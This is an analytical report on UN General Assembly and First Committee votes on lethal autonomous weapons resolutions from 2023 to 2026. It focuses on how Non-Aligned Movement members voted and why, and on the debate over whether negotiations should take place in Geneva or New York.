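In December 2023, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General in resolution 78/241 to collect states' views on the weapons and report back the next year. A year later, in resolution 79/62, it set up informal talks in New York open to every UN member, which Human Rights Watch (2024) called a new forum. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 96 states attended those talks in May 2025.

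The 2025 resolution sent most of the work back to Geneva, and the Assembly encouraged only "further exchanges" in place of more talks in New York. The preamble noted the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on a binding instrument but did not commit anyone to holding them. The UN General Assembly's draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), listed international criminal law among the rules that apply to the weapons. The adopted version, resolution 80/57, omitted it but kept human rights law.

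Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and Løvold both report 163 votes in favour in the 2026 vote. No earlier committee vote had that number in favour. This resolution did not start negotiations either.

| First Committee vote | For–against–abstaining | Members of the Movement against | Members of the Movement abstaining | Later plenary vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
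| 1 November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger | Iran, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, United Arab Emirates | 152 in favour |
| 5 November 2024 | 161–3–13 | Totals only | Totals only | 166–3–15 |
| 6 November 2025 | 156–5–8 | Belarus, North Korea | Burundi, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia | 164–6–7 |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 in favour | Totals only | Totals only | – |

The names for 2023 come from the meeting record and those for 2025 from the United Nations secretariat's list of votes. The 2024 committee totals are from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Belarus, North Korea and Russia cast the three votes against in the December 2024 plenary, according to a United Nations press release. India had therefore stopped voting against by then.

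The plenary totals differ from the committee's partly because different delegations attend. In 2024 the number in favour rose by five between November and December. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, lists the five as Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada, all members of the Movement. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly recorded eight more votes in favour and one more against than the committee had. The 2023 committee vote and the 2025 plenary vote both had 164 in favour, which can cause confusion.

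### The 2025 vote, counted in full

Matching the 2025 roll call to the 120 members of the Movement and 73 other states that can vote gives these figures:

| Vote on the whole text, 6 November 2025 | Members of the Movement | Share of 120 | Other states | Share of 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 97 | 80.8% | 59 | 80.8% |
| Against | 2 | 1.7% | 3 | 4.1% |
| Abstained | 4 | 3.3% | 4 | 5.5% |
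| Did not vote | 17 | 14.2% | 7 | 9.6% |

Among states that cast a vote, 94 per cent of members supported the resolution, compared with 89 per cent of other states. A handful of countries account for that difference, so it is little evidence that the group's call for a treaty has much influence on how governments vote. The comparison is also a weak test of that influence, because a resolution this mild attracts governments that do not want a treaty at all.

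The 17 members that did not vote on the 2025 resolution were probably not protesting. Eight of them, including Bolivia, Madagascar and Comoros, had voted in favour in 2023, and another eight did not vote in either year. Only Syria had abstained in 2023. Cabo Verde and Venezuela sponsored the 2025 resolution but did not vote on it.

Delegations also asked for separate votes on 11 paragraphs, and these votes relate more directly to a treaty. On the preambular paragraph that notes the Secretary-General's calls for treaty negotiations, 85 members of the Movement voted in favour and none against. Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Saudi Arabia abstained. On the operative paragraph that asks the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations", 83 members voted in favour. Belarus voted against, and India, Iran, Nepal, North Korea and Saudi Arabia abstained.

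India voted that day for the resolution as a whole, for the paragraph noting the calls to negotiate, and for keeping the subject on the Assembly's agenda. It abstained on the paragraph about future negotiations and on the one encouraging further exchanges among states. It seems to have accepted a resolution that left the work in Geneva, while withholding support from the parts that pointed towards a treaty or more talks elsewhere. Nicaragua voted for both paragraphs on negotiations but abstained on the resolution as a whole.

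### Which members dissented

Eleven members voted against or abstained in at least one of the two roll calls. Only Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Saudi Arabia did so in both. India, Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates had switched to voting in favour by 2025. North Korea went from abstaining to voting against, while Burundi and Nicaragua went from voting in favour to abstaining.

Only two of the nine members that dissented in 2023, India and Iran, explained their votes at the meeting. The positions of the others have to be inferred from how they voted, which can be puzzling. The United Arab Emirates voted for all four operative paragraphs but abstained on the full text, while Niger abstained on each of those paragraphs and then voted against the full text. Closer ties with Russia may explain the votes of Mali and Niger, which both had military governments, though Burkina Faso's military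 government was also moving closer to Russia and voted in favour.

Some members' votes may have had little to do with autonomous weapons. Two days before the 2025 vote, the committee voted on a British draft on responsible behaviour in outer space. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and North Korea voted against it alongside Russia and China. All four then opposed or abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, which suggests a general alignment in disarmament votes. The pattern did not hold for every member, since Cuba also voted against the British draft but sponsored the autonomous weapons resolution, and Saudi Arabia and Burundi supported the British draft but abstained on autonomous weapons.

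### Geneva or New York

Most of the argument in 2023 was about where states should discuss the weapons. India said the CCW was the right place because it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns, and that parallel talks would duplicate effort and resources. Iran objected as a state outside the CCW, saying that the expert group should concentrate on the convention's parties and that trying to extend the group's reach was improper.

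Like Iran, Indonesia and Egypt are not parties to the CCW, but they drew the opposite conclusion. Indonesia voted for the resolution because it would bring non-parties into the discussion. Egypt said that the UN was the most inclusive and equitable place to make rules, and proposed that the Disarmament Commission also take up the subject. It blamed the slow progress in Geneva on states that resisted fair rules for everyone because they believed they could keep "absolute dominance" in the technology. Egypt thus linked the choice of forum to the Movement's complaint about unequal technology more directly than the group's New York paragraph does.

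South Africa shared some of India's worry but voted for the resolution as a whole. It abstained on the paragraph requesting a report by the Secretary-General, saying that states should respect the CCW process, that the CCW's parties had already made their views clear and that the report would be expensive. Congo, Lesotho and Namibia also abstained on that paragraph. Pakistan, a CCW party, wanted a new protocol negotiated in the expert group but welcomed a chance to hear from the wider UN membership.

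The disagreement is over who can stop a treaty. Human Rights Watch wrote that a handful of major military powers had repeatedly used the CCW's consensus rule to block proposals for negotiations. A majority in the General Assembly could start negotiations over their objections. Governments that prefer the CCW talks in Geneva can reply that the states developing the weapons take part there, and that a treaty without those states would restrain few of the weapons that matter. Both points are sound, and a government's choice depends largely on whether it thinks a treaty without the main military powers would be worth having. India also has to consider that it would have no veto in the Assembly.

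By 2025 the drafters had granted most of what the CCW's defenders asked for. This probably made it easier for India to vote in favour, but it did not persuade Belarus, Iran or Saudi Arabia, and North Korea's position hardened.

### Definitions and human rights

Iran said the 2023 draft did not clearly define lethal autonomous weapons or the scope of the term. India wanted states to agree on definitions first, with the emphasis on the word "lethal", and objected to concepts, such as regional stability, that it said states had not agreed on.

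The resolutions have "lethal" in their titles but mostly use "autonomous weapons systems" in the text. Without "lethal", the subject could include systems designed to destroy equipment rather than people. A state that already uses such systems, for example to shoot down incoming missiles, has a practical reason to insist on the narrower term.

India largely agrees with the group on this point, since the Movement's CCW parties have also asked for common definitions in Geneva. They differ over timing, because the Movement says a treaty is urgent, whereas India in 2023 wanted more work on common understandings. A government could keep asking for a better definition for years to avoid negotiating, and negotiators usually settle definitions while they write a treaty. India's objection has lost some of its force since September 2026, when the CCW's parties agreed on a text defining the weapons.

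Iran also said it was inappropriate to bring human rights into the resolution or any other First Committee document. Yet the Movement's speech in the committee a year earlier had named human rights law among the rules that should guide states. When the committee voted in 2025 on the paragraph saying that international law, including human rights law, applies to the weapons, Iran abstained again, as did fellow members Belarus, India, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia.

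### Whether new law is needed

In 2023 neither India nor Iran argued that existing law is enough. Russia, Israel and Türkiye, which are not members of the Movement, did. The dissenting members rejected the resolution without openly rejecting the Movement's main demand, though their silence does not prove that they agree with it. In 2025, when the resolution no longer threatened the CCW's role, India still abstained on the paragraph about future negotiations, which suggests that its doubts went beyond the choice of forum.

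Egypt and Pakistan, on the other side, were more direct. Egypt wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of other military uses of AI that could threaten security or civilians. It also asked that any guidelines on military AI leave room for such a ban, presumably because it feared voluntary rules would become a substitute. Pakistan called for a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations, close to what the Movement's CCW parties ask for in Geneva.

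### Members that sponsor the resolutions

Fifteen of the 31 sponsors of the 2025 draft belong to the Movement. The Philippines, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka were among its 11 main sponsors, and Cuba, Guatemala and Venezuela also sponsored it from the start. Barbados, Cabo Verde, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, Trinidad and Tobago, Vanuatu and the State of Palestine joined later.

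That is about one member in eight. Sponsoring a resolution is easy, but a government does it publicly and in its own name, so it is better evidence of a national position than the group statement is. The UN library's entry for resolution 80/57 probably contains a cataloguing error. It names Russia and China as additional sponsors, but Russia had voted against the text less than a month before the plenary.

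Some governments want to go further than any of the resolutions. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a project that monitors states' positions.

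Support for a treaty in principle is broader. During the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). At least 65 of the governments that had voted for the resolution a few weeks earlier are therefore not on the campaign's list of treaty supporters. The total is also smaller than the Movement's membership, so the campaign, which has reason to want a high total, does not count every member as a supporter on the strength of the group's statement.

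### The group's silence on the resolutions

Nobody explained a vote on behalf of the Movement when the committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023, though groups can give joint explanations if their members agree. At the same meeting, Jordan explained for the Arab Group why its members had abstained on paragraphs about small arms and ammunition. Jordan gave no such explanation for the autonomous weapons resolution. Egypt and Jordan voted for that resolution, while Saudi Arabia, Syria and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

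The Movement does seek votes for its own drafts. Near the end of that meeting, Cuba urged all delegations to support three of them, on development, the environment and multilateralism. Four members voted against the autonomous weapons resolution and five abstained, so the group could hardly have agreed on a common line. Indonesia and Uganda, which speak for the Movement in the committee, voted in favour in both 2023 and 2025, but as individual states.

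A member can accept the group's paragraph and vote against a resolution without breaking any rule, and often without contradicting itself. The call for a treaty does not commit Iran or North Korea, which are outside the CCW. For CCW parties, the paragraph mostly concerns the CCW, while the 2023 resolution was partly an attempt to involve the General Assembly. India could say that it opposed involving the General Assembly, not the treaty.

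This defence is much harder to make for Belarus, which is a party to the CCW. Four weeks after Uganda delivered the Movement's 2025 statement, Belarus voted against the paragraph asking the CCW's parties to complete the expert group's work with a view to future negotiations. The paragraph proposed no second forum and set no deadline. The Movement's statement goes further than the paragraph by saying that the instrument should be binding, which weakens any objection from Belarus that the paragraph prejudged the expert group's mandate, which left the nature of the instrument open.
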